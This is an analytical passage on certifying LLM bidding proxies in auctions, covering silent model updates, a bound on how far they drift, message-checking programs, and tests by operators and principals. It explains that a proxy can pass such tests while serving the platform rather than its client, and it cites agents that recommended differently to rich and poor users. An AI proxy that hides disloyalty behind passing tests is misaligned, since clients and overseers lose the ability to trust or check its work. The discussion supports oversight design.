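A certificate describes one version of a proxy. After an update, the same report may lead to a different bid, so the old test is not direct evidence about the new version. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a company could change the incentives in all its negotiations just by upgrading its model, with no visible change in the messages. The difference between models can be large, since only one of the two in their study reliably bid its exact value.

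Sometimes the tester can't tell that a model's version has changed. For most of the models in Dube's experiments, the recorded name was an alias that the provider can point to a new version at any time. Dube calls such a silent update "an uncertified mechanism change".

Retesting after every small update would be wasteful, so Dube bounds how much an update can change the gain from lying measured in an earlier test. If an update changes each of n participants' messages by at most Δ, and a change of 1 in any message changes anyone's payoff by at most L, then no payoff changes by more than LnΔ. The gain from lying is the difference between two payoffs, so it changes by at most 2LnΔ.

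The operator can therefore publish a limit above the largest gain found in testing and retest when further updates could push the gain past that limit. Suppose the test found a largest gain of 2, and the operator publishes a limit of 5. With three participants and L equal to 1, an update that moves bids by at most 0.10 could add up to 0.60 to the gain. The limit still holds after five such updates, but the sixth requires a new test. The need to retest depends on how far the proxy drifts in total, not on how often its provider updates it.

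An ordinary auction doesn't fit these assumptions well. If two bids are a cent apart, moving one of them by two cents can change who wins and make the bidders' profits jump, so no fixed L covers every case. Averaging over many possible rival bids smooths out these jumps only if those bids are well spread out. The operator also needs to know the largest change in the proxy's message for any possible report. For a language model, this is another quantity the operator can only estimate by sampling.

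### What a market operator can test

The operator sees every message, so it can check whether messages follow the rules. Albayaydh and Zhao designed a program that reads each message between agents before delivering it. For instance, the program returns offers that arrive out of turn and withholds sealed bids from rivals until the auction closes. Each bidder first sends a coded fingerprint of its bid and reveals the bid later. If the two don't match, the bidder has changed its bid.

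In bargaining between two copies of the same model, with 30 negotiations in each condition, the program made the results more consistent. The standard deviation of the share of possible gains that the agents achieved fell from 15 percentage points to 8 with Llama 3.1 8B, and from 6.6 to 5.8 with Llama 4 Scout. The average share changed little, rising from 76% to 78% with Llama 3.1 8B and falling from 84% to 83% with Llama 4 Scout.

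None of these checks shows whether a bid is truthful. A bid of 45 passes whether the client values the item at 45 or at 60, because the operator doesn't know the client's value. To test truthfulness, the operator has to invent clients and assign them values. It can do this for each model, each version and each description of the rules it plans to publish. Checking only who won isn't enough, because false bids can still produce the right winner.

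Even a thorough test of this kind checks only how the proxy turns a known value into a bid. It doesn't show the operator what a real client told the proxy, or whether the proxy understood it. The client's instructions may also include something that affects bidding but wasn't in the test. For example, a remark about lower bids and lower payments changed how GPT-4 bid in Fish and colleagues' auctions.

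### What a principal can test

Unlike the operator, the principal knows what the item is worth to them. If the proxy shows its bid to the principal before sending it, the principal can compare the bid with that value.

How much users can learn from checking a proxy's bids depends on the auction rule. In a second-price auction, any bid other than the user's value is a mistake, but in a first-price auction, users can't judge a bid below their value without knowing something about the competition. Strategy-proof rules therefore make proxies easier to supervise, as well as making honesty the best strategy.

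A principal can also test whether honesty gets the best result by describing the same pretend client to the proxy several times, once truthfully and then with exaggerated or understated values. If a false description leads to a better bid, the proxy isn't doing the best it can with a true one. This is a small version of Dube's experiment, but Dube knew exactly how the rival's bids were distributed and could calculate which bid was better. Few customers could do that outside a strategy-proof auction, and a preference for a quiet hotel has no number to exaggerate or understate.

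### Why a good result doesn't certify loyalty

A proxy can pass these tests without working for its client, because different aims can produce the same bids. One proxy might work out the best bid for its client, while another just copies the number the client types. If the client values the item at 60 and types 60, both proxies bid 60 in a second-price auction, and no test there could tell them apart. In a first-price auction, the first would bid less than 60, while the second would still bid 60 and leave the client no profit if it won. A proxy that tried to increase the platform's revenue could also bid exactly as the client would want wherever the platform's interests and the client's coincide.

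A certificate that clients can't gain by lying doesn't prove good service either, because within-range regret can be zero even for a useless proxy.

The operator may also be the wrong party to issue such a certificate. In online advertising, the platform often runs both the auction and the programs that bid in it. It can see every report and bid, which makes testing much easier, but it earns more when its clients pay more. Dube's results also assume that the platform uses the rules and proxies it has published, which an advertiser usually can't check.

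Dube calls certifying a proxy's loyalty the most consequential problem that the work leaves open, and suggests that until someone solves it, principals should tell the proxy only what it needs to reach their best outcome. Someone who wants the cheapest flight to Chicago has to name the city and the dates, but not their salary. Priyanshu and colleagues' experiment supports this advice, since hiding users' finances from the agents almost eliminated the difference between their recommendations to rich and poor users.
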